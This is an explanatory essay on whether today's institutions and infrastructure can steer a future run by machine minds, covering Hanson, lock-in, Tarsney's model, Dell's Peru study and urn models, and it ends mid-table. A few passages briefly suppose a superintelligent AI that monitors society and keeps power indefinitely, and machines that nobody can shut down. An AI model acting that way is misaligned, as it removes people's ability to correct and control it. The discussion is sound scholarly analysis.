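# Can choices made now about institutions and infrastructure steer a long-run future run by machine minds?

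## The question and Robin Hanson's 2016 answer

Some economists and philosophers study whether people alive now can shape a future in which machine minds do almost all the work. Machine minds are artificial systems that can do most of the work that now needs a human mind, whether engineers design them or copy them from a brain. Decisions that governments, companies and programmers make today about laws, networks and markets might have lasting effects on such a society. The effects might also fade until the future is the same as if no one had tried to change it, which people in the field call washing out.

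The economist Robin Hanson treated this question as a practical problem in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016). He measures dominance by pay, weighting each task by what people spend to get it done. By that measure, humans were still far more valuable than robots in 2016, because they collected far more money in total. In the future he imagines, nearly all of that money goes to machines or their owners. Machines would also make most of the concrete decisions that need a detailed grasp of context, though humans might still choose the most abstract policies. "Rule" in his title therefore refers mostly to who does the work, and leaves open who holds formal authority.

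Hanson complains that people who discuss the distant future mostly talk about what they want from it. They say less about which futures are feasible, and least about how anyone today could bring one about. He takes up that last topic. Before asking how to make the distant future better, he asks the easier question of how to make it noticeably different at all.

### Why it is hard to leave a mark

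Hanson asks readers to imagine standing in a river, miles from the ocean, and trying to change the water next to them in a way that someone they care about will notice at the river's mouth. They can splash, heat the water with a torch or drop in a rock, but the current will smooth out the effects. A dam holds the water back only until it fills and overflows. A bottle tough enough to survive the rapids might reach the person, and diverting the river so that it meets the ocean somewhere else might also work, though neither is easy.

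Hanson thinks that much of society, like the river, has restoring forces, which return a system to its earlier state after a disturbance. If one more sandwich shop opens in a city, some shop may soon go out of business, leaving the same number as before. Demand for sandwiches sets that number, and the new shop doesn't change demand. Hanson offers an analogy and some everyday examples but does not measure how much of the world works this way, so the river is better read as a warning about where to expect failure than as a finding.

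Hanson had used a river to make a different point in an earlier contest essay, *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*. In it, the reader is clinging to a log in fast water at night and can hear rapids ahead. A swimmer with limited strength should work out where the current is going and which spots are within reach before starting to swim. Hanson also wrote that the world today is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it. That is hard to check, since nobody can observe the world in which they never tried. The claim also covers only deliberate attempts. People who farmed, fought and raised children changed the future a great deal without planning to.

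### The list of ways

The 2016 essay then goes through the ways someone might get past the restoring forces.

A system can have more than one stable state, and a push at the right moment may tip it from one into another. If enough people get used to having extra sandwich shops, for example, a fashion for sandwiches might develop and keep those shops in business. Political coalitions can be stable in the same way, so someone might try to tip a country into a new set of alliances. Hanson is not very hopeful about this approach because fashions pass, stable states are hard to map, and people rarely find themselves close to a tipping point. He also suspects that recent shifts in the values people express in politics owe more to fashion and circumstance than to changes in fundamental values.

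Some things, such as academic insights and good technical designs, accumulate instead of reverting. They stay useful outside the setting that produced them, so a person who contributes one can expect it to last. But somebody else would probably have found it soon afterwards, and in that case the inventor's influence doesn't last.

The economy as a whole accumulates too, though Hanson's emphasis on this has shifted. In 2016 he observed that faster growth might only bring the same future a bit earlier. In a 2018 blog post, *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe*, he called speeding up or slowing down innovation and growth the one robust way to have a big influence on the distant future, because an expanding economy magnifies any small change in its present size. The extreme case is causing or preventing extinction. The two positions are compatible, because growth changes both when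 a given future arrives and how large it is at any date. Steering the future requires affecting its character, which Hanson admits in the later post most people would rather fight over.

Saving can give someone more influence later than they have now if investments earn more than the economy grows, as Hanson says they have through most of history. A fund that grows faster than the economy can buy a rising share of the world's resources. But the saver must be able to reliably control how others eventually spend the money. Hanson lists several ways to try: living a long time, teaching the plan to one's children and grandchildren, founding an organisation committed to it, or taking over a church or government and committing it to the plan.

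Other things last anyway, such as rocks, buildings and constitutions. Some of the most durable are the ways people coordinate, by living in the same places, speaking the same languages and sharing laws. A change to one of these can last a very long time because it is hard to reverse. But it is equally hard to make, and few people are ever in a position to do so.

In the 2018 post, Hanson suggested getting around that difficulty by influencing a system while it is still easy to change, before it becomes rigid. His examples include children, young firms and technical standards, the shared rules that let separately made devices work together. The people who shaped the early structure of AM radio and fax machines had influence out of proportion to their numbers, and he remembers people around Xanadu, an early project that aimed to influence the future web, hoping for the same. Such influence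 shrinks when the technology declines, as fax machines have.

The most common strategy in the history of life, by far, has been to have descendants who have descendants of their own. Hanson infers from its dominance over billions of years that the restoring forces against it must on average be fairly weak. His proposed explanation is that a complex world keeps adjusting to fit whatever is already in it, so the more things like you there are now, the more room there will be for things like you later.

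This argument shows only that lineages persist, but someone who wants to steer the future usually cares about what the lineage will do. A commenter on the 2018 post made roughly this objection, that more descendants help your side of a future fight only if they share your view of it. Hanson himself gives the best support for the objection in his 2026 post *AI is Acceleration*, where he writes that descendants have consistently changed their priorities and values even when their ancestors disapproved. He expects AI systems to do the same.

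Destruction, the last item on the list, is tempting because it is easier than creation. Hanson points out that it fits poorly with the strategy of filling the world with things like oneself, because although organisms kill rivals and societies go to war, unfocused destruction rarely leaves anyone with more descendants.

### Three routes into a machine society

Hanson then considers engineered AI, which he calls traditional robots. People build these machine minds by programming or training them, as they have built software for decades. He describes three ways to influence a society of such robots.

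The savings route is to save resources and entrust them to people or organisations that will spend them later. Someone who only wants their descendants to be comfortable can simply leave them the money.

The political route is for people who dislike the overall shape a machine society would take if nobody coordinated it. If enough of them feel strongly, they can build large institutions to make and enforce rules. Hanson says these institutions need monitoring detailed enough to catch violations and penalties strong enough to deter them. If organisations stand to profit a lot from doing things the decentralised way, the rules may have to be global, presumably because the profitable activity would otherwise move to places without them.

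The structural route is the most unusual of the three. Machine society may grow gradually out of the parts of present society that most resemble it. If so, Hanson writes, people may be able to shape it by deciding how to organise the most computer-intensive parts of society now. For example, someone who wants a machine society to have relatively decentralised security mechanisms could promote their development and adoption now. Such mechanisms spread control over who can do what on a computer system across many parties. Similarly, someone who fears that a few firms will dominate a particular industry in the machine society could work to keep concentration low in that industry today. A shortened version of the essay in MIT Technology Review includes only the example about firms.

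Hanson's two examples differ in a way that affects whether the route can work. A security mechanism is a design that later programmers can reuse along with the software that contains it, whereas industry concentration results from costs and competition. If those favour a few large firms, an industry that regulators have kept fragmented may well concentrate again once they stop intervening, as in the sandwich shop example.

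Hanson offers all three routes as possibilities and does not rank them. He calls saving "straightforward", but only in the sense that the idea is simple. The structural route in particular depends on how much machines change existing arrangements. Hanson thinks they might take over the roles that humans leave one by one, with cities, industries and firms changing little. He thinks it also possible that machines will differ so much from humans in cost and productivity that quite different arrangements become more efficient. Even then, he argues, the large software systems of the past are the best available guide to the structure of a machine society, unless someone has a good reason to expect otherwise. He takes no position on whether decentralised security or low concentration would be good, and uses them to illustrate how someone with such a preference could act on it.

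### Brain emulations

The rest of the essay concerns a second kind of machine mind. A brain emulation, which Hanson shortens to "em", is a computer model of one particular human brain. Technicians would scan the brain's cells and their connections, then build a model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model would behave very much as the original person did, remember that person's past, and be able to hold a conversation or a job.

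The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal dynamics. A language model that imitated someone's writing perfectly would still not be an emulation of that person. Human emulations remain far off. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, no experiment has yet recorded every spike from every neuron in any organism's brain.

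Emulations would give people another way to influence the long-run future. A person whose brain is the source of many emulations strongly influences what they are like, as do that person's parents. Hanson sees this as a new form of the old strategy of having descendants. He also expects emulations to fit into existing jobs and institutions more easily than engineered AI would, so more of today's arrangements could survive the transition. In 2016 he thought emulations would probably come first, within about a century, and that engineered AI would take two to four centuries to do nearly all jobs. Engineered AI has since advanced far faster than he forecast.

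### Path dependence and lock-in

The river represents a system in which history matters little, because the water ends up in the same place whatever anyone does upstream. Economists call the opposite case path dependence. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far back in time, including chance events, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard layout, which dates from the typewriters of the 1870s and is still in use.

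David explains the idea with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this. After thousands of draws the share of red balls hardly changes, but it can settle almost anywhere between none and all, depending mostly on the first few draws. In the stronger version that David applies to keyboards, each choice of a design lowers the cost of choosing it again, without limit. One colour's share then approaches 100 per cent, and nobody can tell at the start which colour. An extra red ball near the beginning can change the later outcome, whereas a rock in Hanson's river changes almost nothing. David said that his story was an illustration, and that how much of the world works like this was an open empirical question.

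Lock-in is a related term that people use loosely. The most careful definition comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They count an important feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. Suppose that in one decade five forms of world government each have a 20 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run, and that by the next decade one of them has a 95 per cent chance. On this definition, the form of government locked in somewhere between the two, even if that government does not exist yet.

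Human extinction qualifies as a lock-in event, as would a wave of space settlement that sends independent groups in different directions and makes global coordination permanently infeasible. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues don't use this definition because it requires saying who would be unable to make the change. For example, a government of AI systems might be able to rewrite its constitution tomorrow, but its builders made it prefer the constitution as it stands. It is unclear whether change is "impossible" in that case, but the probability of change is plainly low. They concede that their own definition has a weakness, because it treats a rash decision to freeze society in its present form the same as the settled view of people who have thought for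 a long time, remain open to argument and are unlikely to change their minds.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls theirs the best definition of lock-in he knows, but still finds the word awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he explains that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape, while in many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course but never do. Defining a locked-in society as one that stays the same doesn't work either, because a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. An early event might also settle a great deal about the long run without freezing anything. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. Either country's system of government might change dramatically later on, and the difference could still matter. Hanson has used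 the term more narrowly. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of a book by MacAskill, he took value lock-in to be a future point when the values that control actions stop changing.

MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for an effect that meets three conditions. It could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently, it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the lifetime of civilisation, and it should change what a reasonable person expects the value of the future to be. He sees no sharp boundary between this and lock-in, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". Lock-in is then the strong form of persistent path-dependence, a sharp and lasting narrowing of the ways some feature of the future could turn out.

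*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, a technical report with a similar aim by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, treats the total value of any feature of the world as its significance (its average value per unit of time) multiplied by its persistence (how long it lasts). Contingency is how much of that total is due to a particular decision, given what would have happened otherwise. Hanson's example of an innovation that somebody else was about to discover can score very high on significance and persistence, but its contingency is close to zero, so the inventor has changed very little.

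### Four questions for any route

Hanson's list and MacAskill's conditions between them suggest four questions for anyone considering the savings, political or structural route.

1. Can people still change the choice? Durable arrangements are mostly closed to influence by the time anyone notices that they are durable. A standard that engineers are still drafting is open in a way that a national language isn't.

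2. Will it last? Restoring forces may undo it, or the thing it shaped may fall out of use. Other people may undo it on purpose, too. Hanson's first 2018 post assumed a world in which nobody else was trying to control the future, and he dropped that assumption in a sequel, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*.

3. Will it carry over into a machine society? A choice could survive for a century among humans and disappear within a year of machines taking over the work, if the arrangement only made sense for creatures with human costs and human limits. MacAskill's conditions include this under persistence. It deserves separate treatment because the structural route depends on it more than on anything else.

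4. Can anyone predict the effect on outcomes? Suppose that decentralised security did survive into a machine society. It might stop a single ruler from seizing control of every machine, or it might stop anybody from shutting down machines that had become dangerous. Someone who promotes it today needs some reason to think that the first is more likely, or more important, than the second.

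## Why most early choices leave no lasting trace

An early choice affects the long run only as long as the world remains different from how it would have been without that choice. The difference can disappear because the chosen arrangement ends, or because something equivalent would have arisen anyway.

### How an effect fades

Restoring forces pull a system back to where it was. In Hanson's example, demand limits the number of sandwich shops. Suppose someone opens ten more shops than a city can support, and a fifth of the surplus closes each year. After ten years, about one extra shop is left. Opening a hundred surplus shops instead of ten would delay that point by only another ten years. Hanson suspects that whole economies behave similarly. Someone might help one sector grow faster than the rest, but if the sectors have a natural balance, the favoured one will lose its lead.

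Random change does less to erase the effect of an early choice than a restoring force does. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values get better or worse by one step at random in each period. Someone who moves the society from +2 to +3 improves its expected position by one step at every later date. The random steps will soon make that contribution impossible to see, but they don't cancel it, because they don't pull the society back towards a fixed level.

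Other choices have no lasting effect because somebody else would have made them. If a programmer publishes a design that a rival would have published T years later, the programmer has changed T years of history, however long people go on using the design. (The exception is when the two versions differ in some detail that later users come to depend on.)

Finally, an unrelated event can wipe out the difference an early choice made. If a revolution replaces a country's whole tax code, it no longer matters who won a fight over a clause in the old one. Wars, bankruptcies and new technologies can have the same effect, and so can competitors who manage without an arrangement and outgrow those who keep it.

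Some differences escape all of these, but they tend to be useless. Tarsney points out that someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years and wouldn't have been there otherwise.

### A constant chance of ending

The simplest model of fading gives an arrangement the same chance h of ending in every year, whatever its age. It then survives t years with probability

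$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

At h = 1 per cent, half of all such arrangements have ended after about 69 years. About 4 in 100,000 last a thousand years. The same formula gives these results for other values of h:

| Chance of ending each year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 3 in 100,000 | practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 4 in 100,000 |
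| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

A law or technical standard with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year is almost certain to be gone within a thousand years, though few people would worry about losing it next year.

Replaceability fits into the same model. Let g be the yearly chance that the world without the arrangement would have acquired it anyway. The difference between the two worlds lasts only until the arrangement ends in one or appears in the other, so it survives t years with probability (1−h)^t × (1−g)^t. With h at 1 per cent and g at 4 per cent, the half-life of the difference is just under 14 years. Replaceability doesn't change how long the arrangement lasts, but it greatly reduces the influence of the person who introduced it.

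These numbers depend heavily on h staying constant. Suppose the yearly chance of ending is 1 per cent for the first century, 0.1 per cent for the second, and keeps falling tenfold each century after that. The chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 33 per cent, over 7,000 times the chance with a constant 1 per cent. Arrangements might really become safer as they age. Some institutions might also keep reducing their own risk, which some writers call lock-in escape velocity.

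Even if no arrangement becomes safer with age, not knowing h has a similar effect. Suppose an arrangement has a constant yearly risk that is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which the risk is low. Averaging the two risks first, to 0.505 per cent, would give a chance of only 0.6 per cent. If the arrangement still exists after 500 years, the odds are better than 99 to 1 that its yearly risk is the lower one.

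The yearly chance that an arrangement ends can also jump. A single year at 90 per cent is about as likely to end it as 229 years at 1 per cent. If the arrival of machine minds causes such a jump, an arrangement's earlier stability is little evidence of whether it will survive.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney builds a constant hazard into a larger model to test longtermism, the view that the possible effects of our actions on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. He examines the objection that such effects may be too hard to predict. Perhaps nothing anyone can do would make a lasting difference, or perhaps some actions would but nobody can tell which. Tarsney finds the second possibility much more plausible, because someone who knew the true chances of every outcome could almost certainly find some sequence of actions that improved the far future.

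His working example compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he takes as one unit of value. The alternative is research that reduces the risk of human extinction, and its expected value is

$$EV = p\int_0^{t_f}\Big[v_e + v_s\,n\big((t-t_l)s\big)\Big]e^{-rt}\,dt$$

Here p is how much the research raises the probability that the world is in the desired state when the far future begins. Tarsney puts that date a thousand years from now and measures t from it. The square brackets contain the value of being in that state at time t. In them, $v_e$ is the value per year on Earth, $v_s$ is the value per year for each settled star, and n is the number of stars within reach of settlers who leave at time $t_l$ and travel at speed s. Tarsney calls this the cubic growth model because n grows roughly with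 the cube of the settlers' travel time. The upper limit $t_f$ is the time when the universe can no longer support life.

The last factor, $e^{-rt}$, is the probability that no "exogenous nullifying event" has happened by time t, where r is the expected number of such events per year. Such an event puts the world into or out of the desired state regardless of what anyone did earlier. For example, a later catastrophe could destroy a civilisation that the research had saved, or a new intelligent species could evolve on an Earth where humans had died out. For small values, r is the sum of h and g from the simpler model. A choice makes a lasting difference only if the state it brings about persists and the state it prevents would have persisted too.

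Tarsney chooses numbers that are mostly unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour in that time to the task. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p, the resulting increase in the chance of survival, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people.

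With these inputs, extinction research beats the health programmes if r, the rate of nullifying events, is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. If humans never settle other stars, the value of the research is roughly $p\,v_e/r$, and r must be below 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years. In the cubic growth model, cutting r from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 multiplies the value of the research by about 10,000, because the effect lasts longer and reaches far more stars. The thresholds also depend on the other inputs. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system one day holds a hundred times as much value as it does now, the threshold without settlement of other stars rises to 0.006 a year.

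Without estimating r itself, Tarsney argues that people should give at least a one-in-a-million chance to a future that has both space settlement and an r of one in a million or less. That probability is enough to make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. He concedes that the argument may then rest on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, which many people think is a bad basis for decisions.

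For anyone hoping to influence a machine society through institutions or infrastructure, two other features of the model probably matter more than these thresholds. The first is r, which Tarsney suspects is higher for institutional reforms and changes in social values than for preventing extinction. People can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) think longtermist arguments may hold up better for institutions than for individual people. That doesn't contradict Tarsney, who compares reforms with preventing extinction.

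Second, the integral starts a thousand years from now. Everything that happens to a choice before then, including the arrival of machine minds, is lumped into p. A technical standard with a 1 per cent yearly risk of being abandoned has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of lasting that long.

### Thorstad's doubts and the case for persistent states

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism*, first circulated in 2021, that longtermist reasoning applies to far fewer decisions than its supporters believe. One of his reasons, which he calls rapid diminution, is that for most actions the probability of a long-run effect falls quickly as the size of the effect increases. If an effect ten times as large is half as likely, the largest effects dominate the action's expected value. If it is a hundred times less likely, each tenfold increase in size adds only a tenth as much expected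 value as the one before, so the largest effects contribute little.

Thorstad's evidence comes from persistence studies, in which economists look for present-day effects of events long ago. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. These are strong examples of restoring forces, but comparing areas within one country can't detect an effect that the whole country shares. Thorstad himself notes that the atomic bombings ended a major war.

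He also argues that an action's possible good and bad effects often cancel out in expectation. He calls this "washing out" too, though he doesn't mean that the effect fades. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government or that founder's chief opponent. Rome's sack of Carthage had lasting effects, but it is still very hard to say whether they were good or bad.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions fade in this way. They deny that this is true for a society deciding how to spend its resources, and to show this they need only one available option whose effects last. Their argument relies on persistent states, which are conditions the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. With Elliott Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), they compare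 the world to a golf ball that the wind is blowing around a putting green. The ball keeps moving while it is on the turf, but if it falls into a hole it stays there. So the way to have a lasting effect is to find two holes of different value that the ball might soon fall into, and change how likely it is to fall into one rather than the other.

Extinction is their clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again, and survival also tends to persist. Their other main example is a world controlled by a superintelligent AI. It wouldn't age, and it could copy itself and monitor every part of society, so it might keep power as long as civilisation lasted. The evidence for this example is much thinner, because nobody has seen such a government and the argument depends on what the AI would be able to do.

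Thorstad grants that preventing extinction can have lasting effects. Since the 1990s the Space Guard Survey has found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of 70 million dollars, and he accepts that this may have been a case where the long run mattered most. So the disagreement is mainly about how many choices resemble asteroid detection. Someone who promotes decentralised security today in order to shape a machine society still has to show that it would lead to a state that lasts, which the asteroid example doesn't establish.

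### A forced-labour system in Peru

Some economists have found effects that seem to have lasted for centuries. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied the mita, a forced-labour system that the Spanish government ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. It required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Communities just outside the mita's boundary sent nobody.

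Dell used that boundary to separate the effect of the mita from everything else that varies across the Andes. Her method, regression discontinuity, assumes that other relevant factors change smoothly with location, so that a sudden jump at the line is evidence of the mita's effect. In simplified form, she fitted

$$\text{outcome} = \gamma \times \text{mita} + f(\text{location}) + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

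where "mita" is 1 for districts inside the boundary and 0 for the rest. The function f captures smooth geographical trends, which leaves γ to measure the jump.

Dell restricted the study to a stretch of the mita boundary in southern Peru where the two sides had the same elevation and a similar ethnic make-up. Spanish inspectors had also set nearly the same taxes on both sides in 1572, based on what each community could afford. The land inside the boundary was somewhat less steep. She left out the city of Cusco, the former Inca capital, because part of its present wealth probably dates from before the mita.

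Her data on living standards came from a 2001 household survey and a 2005 census of schoolchildren's heights. Within 50 kilometres of the boundary, these covered about 1,000 households and 100,000 children aged six to nine. She allowed for location in three ways:

| Smooth trend based on | Household consumption inside the boundary | Children with stunted growth inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
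| Latitude and longitude | 28% lower, not significant | 8.7 percentage points more, weakly significant |
| Distance to Potosí | 28% lower, significant | 7.8 points more, significant |
| Distance to the boundary | 20% lower, significant | 6.4 points more, significant |

Dell summarises the effect as about 25 per cent lower consumption and 6 percentage points more stunting. The height data are the firmer evidence, because the household survey was too small to give a precise estimate for the latitude-and-longitude version, the most flexible of the three.

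The mita ended in 1812, so its effect must have persisted through other channels, which Dell traces to land ownership and public services. Colonial officials restricted large estates inside the boundary, because estate owners would have competed with the state for workers. Outside it, landowners built up secure estates and later lobbied successfully for roads. Soon after the mita ended, Peru abolished the communal land ownership common in the mita districts without giving peasants enforceable titles, and land seizures and rebellions followed. The state broke up the large estates in the 1970s, but the roads remain. Today the districts that supplied workers have fewer road connections and more subsistence farming.

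Dell found little sign that people had moved from poor districts to richer ones over the past 130 years. Such migration might have reduced the differences between districts. More than half of the people in the region live in recognised indigenous communities, and it is hard for an outsider to join one and get land.

If Dell is right, an institution can affect people's lives almost two centuries after its abolition. That supports the hope that early institutional choices matter to some extent, but it gives little reason to think people can steer their long-run effects. The officials who designed the mita wanted to restore silver production, not to decide which districts would have good roads in 2001. They would have had trouble predicting that the districts with powerful landlords would do better, a finding that conflicts with a well-known theory that unequal land ownership is the root of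 Latin America's slow growth.

### Kelly's criticism

In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argues that many persistence studies are much less certain than they look. Economists usually judge a result by its t statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and treat a value above about 2 as significant. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly looked at 25 studies from leading journals. According to the paper's 2020 slides, 14 of the studies report t statistics above 3.3 and six report values above 5.1. A value that high should occur by chance about once in ten million tries.

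His explanation is that places resemble their neighbours. Suppose a researcher surveys 100 households in each of several valleys, and any two households in the same valley have a correlation of 0.2. Each group of 100 then gives about as much information on the valley's average as five independent households would. Treating them as 100 independent households makes the standard error too small and the t statistic more than four times too large. Trends across a map can also mislead, because if incomes and some ancient custom both happen to change from north to south, one will appear to explain the other.

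Kelly tested this in 2019 by generating noise variables that, like real data, had similar values in nearby places. Regressions of one noise variable on another often produced large t statistics, with significance levels that were wrong by several orders of magnitude. When he added three basic checks against spatial trends to the 25 studies in the 2020 paper, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant. Kelly (2021) examined twenty studies and found that few explained modern outcomes substantially better than noise did. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) presents a new regression procedure and a placebo test that replaces the supposed historical cause with noise.

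Dell's mita study is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of regions. She allowed for smooth trends in location, treated households in the same district as related, and found differences in land ownership in records from 1689 and 1940 as well as in modern living standards. Her results remain uncertain because neighbouring districts can also resemble each other, and the household results near the boundary come from only 52 districts. Kelly included the study in his 2019 review, but for this study he replaced only the outcome with noise and left the boundary unchanged.

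When a result loses its statistical significance, the data can't distinguish the effect from chance, but that isn't evidence of no effect. Thorstad cites Kelly to argue that few effects persist, but Kelly's work supports the weaker conclusion that economists know less about persistence than they thought. Kelly's criticism could also weaken Thorstad's own examples. If neighbouring places in Japan and Vietnam were also similar, the bombing studies had less information than their sample sizes suggest and might have missed moderate effects.

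### From centuries to millennia

Even if Dell's estimate is exactly right, one effect that lasted from 1573 to 2001 is weak evidence about the next thousand years. A constant yearly hazard of 0.7 per cent fits the record, since an effect would have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving those 428 years. Its chance of lasting another thousand would then be less than one in a thousand. A hazard of 0.01 per cent also fits, but would make that chance about 90 per cent. The case is enough to rule out a hazard of several per cent a year, but not to tell whether the effect will soon be gone or last for millennia.

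More cases would help, but many would be needed. To be 95 per cent confident that a hazard is below Tarsney's threshold of 0.000135 a year, a historian would need about 22,000 years of observation in which no arrangement ended, such as 55 unrelated arrangements each followed for 400 years. The historian would also have to choose them without knowing how they turned out. Economists who study persistence have good reason to start with places where something seems to have persisted, so the published cases probably overstate how common persistence is.

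There is even less evidence on how well people predict such effects. Thorstad found only a few studies of forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead, with mixed results, and knows of none on a scale of centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields.

Humans also did the work in every past society. The mita's effect lasted partly because families stayed in the same districts and outsiders found it hard to get land there. A hazard rate estimated from Peru therefore depends on how fast humans move, inherit and rebuild. More Peruvian data would not reveal the rate for machines that do none of these things at a human pace.

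## How a choice becomes hard to reverse, and when it can still be changed

The yearly chance that an arrangement ends often depends on how many people rely on it. A railway company with a single isolated line can pick any width of track and change it later. Once its line connects to twenty others, changing the width would cut it off from all of them. So timing matters to anyone who wants to influence the long run, because the same choice may be easy to change in one decade and almost impossible a few decades later.

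### Why people stay with what they have

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces this gauge to horse-drawn coal carts that ran near Newcastle more than two hundred years ago. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with those carts and kept their gauge when he built modern railways. Most engineers since have preferred a broader gauge. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but trains run on the same gauge today at 300 kilometres an hour.

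Puffert explains this with three conditions that David had identified. The first is that the parts of a system have to fit together. A railway replaces its wheels with ones that fit the existing track, and its track with track that fits the existing wheels, so the gauge stays the same even after both have been replaced. The second is increasing returns, which means that an option becomes cheaper or more valuable as more people adopt it. Makers may learn to build it better, or users may gain from being able to connect and trade with each other, which economists call a network effect. The third is a high switching cost, meaning the money, effort or coordination users need to leave one arrangement for another.

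Together these conditions can keep people in an arrangement that all of them would like to leave. Suppose 101 firms use the same data format, and each earns £1 for every other firm it can exchange data with. A new format would raise that to £1.50, but switching costs £20. If all the firms switched, each would make £130 instead of £100. A firm that switched alone would have nobody to exchange data with and would lose £20. Once 49 firms have switched, any other firm would make more by following, but until more do, those 49 make only £52 each, so every firm would rather others went first.

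In *Long Legacies*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists seven ways in which present actions might affect distant descendants. Two of them, "crossroads" and "standards", result from this problem. Crossroads are places around which people have built so much that they can't afford to move individually or manage to move together. For example, he suggests that the site of Earth's first space elevator might continue to handle most of the traffic leaving the planet, even if better sites exist. Standards are conventions and interfaces that persist for the same reason. Hanson suggests that the genetic code, base-ten arithmetic, the ASCII code for storing text, the programming language Java or the Windows operating system might conceivably last for trillions of years.

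A standard such as Windows would need an average yearly chance of ending below one in a trillion to have even odds of lasting a trillion years. Coordination problems can keep a standard in use when a better alternative exists, but they don't bring the risk anywhere near that low, because the users may disappear or somebody may find an easy way to convert. A commenter on the post made a more modest comparison that seems right. Large companies tend to last only decades because rivals compete with them directly, while the metric system has few competitors and is much harder to displace.

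Institutions can persist in much the same way. David (1994) points out in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that past experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. Organisations also depend on internal communication channels and codes, which David compares to long-lasting equipment. A ministry that changed its filing system, job titles and chain of command all at once would have trouble getting any work done during the change.

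### How quickly influence shrinks

David's urn, in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, makes it possible to put numbers on the value of acting early. If the urn has r red balls out of n, the expected share of red after the next draw is

$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1}+\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)\frac{r}{n+1}=\frac{r}{n}$$

Red's expected share stays the same after every draw, so its expected final share equals its starting share. With one red ball and one blue ball, that is 1/2. Adding a single red ball raises it to 2/3. If the urn already has 500 balls of each colour, one more red ball raises the expected share from 500/1,000 to 501/1,001, an increase of about 0.0005. Raising it to 2/3 would then take 500 extra red balls instead of one.

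| Urn before one red ball is added | Red's expected final share afterwards | Chance that red ends up with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 66.7% | 75% |
| 5 red, 5 blue | 54.5% | 62% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 50.5% | 54% |
| 500 red, 500 blue | 50.05% | 51.3% |

Without the extra ball, both columns would show 50 per cent. The ball's effect on which colour has the majority shrinks more slowly than its effect on the colours' shares, because the two colours in a large urn are likely to finish close in number and a tiny push can decide which is ahead. A late push therefore matters more when the largest group takes control than when each group has influence in proportion to its size.

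Acting early doesn't give anyone much certainty. Even if someone adds a red ball to the smallest urn, red has a one in four chance of ending up in the minority.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In the simple urn both colours usually keep a substantial share. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied a stronger kind of feedback in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), after working out an early version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. The value of each technology also grows with the number of people who have already adopted it:

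| | Value of technology A | Value of technology B |
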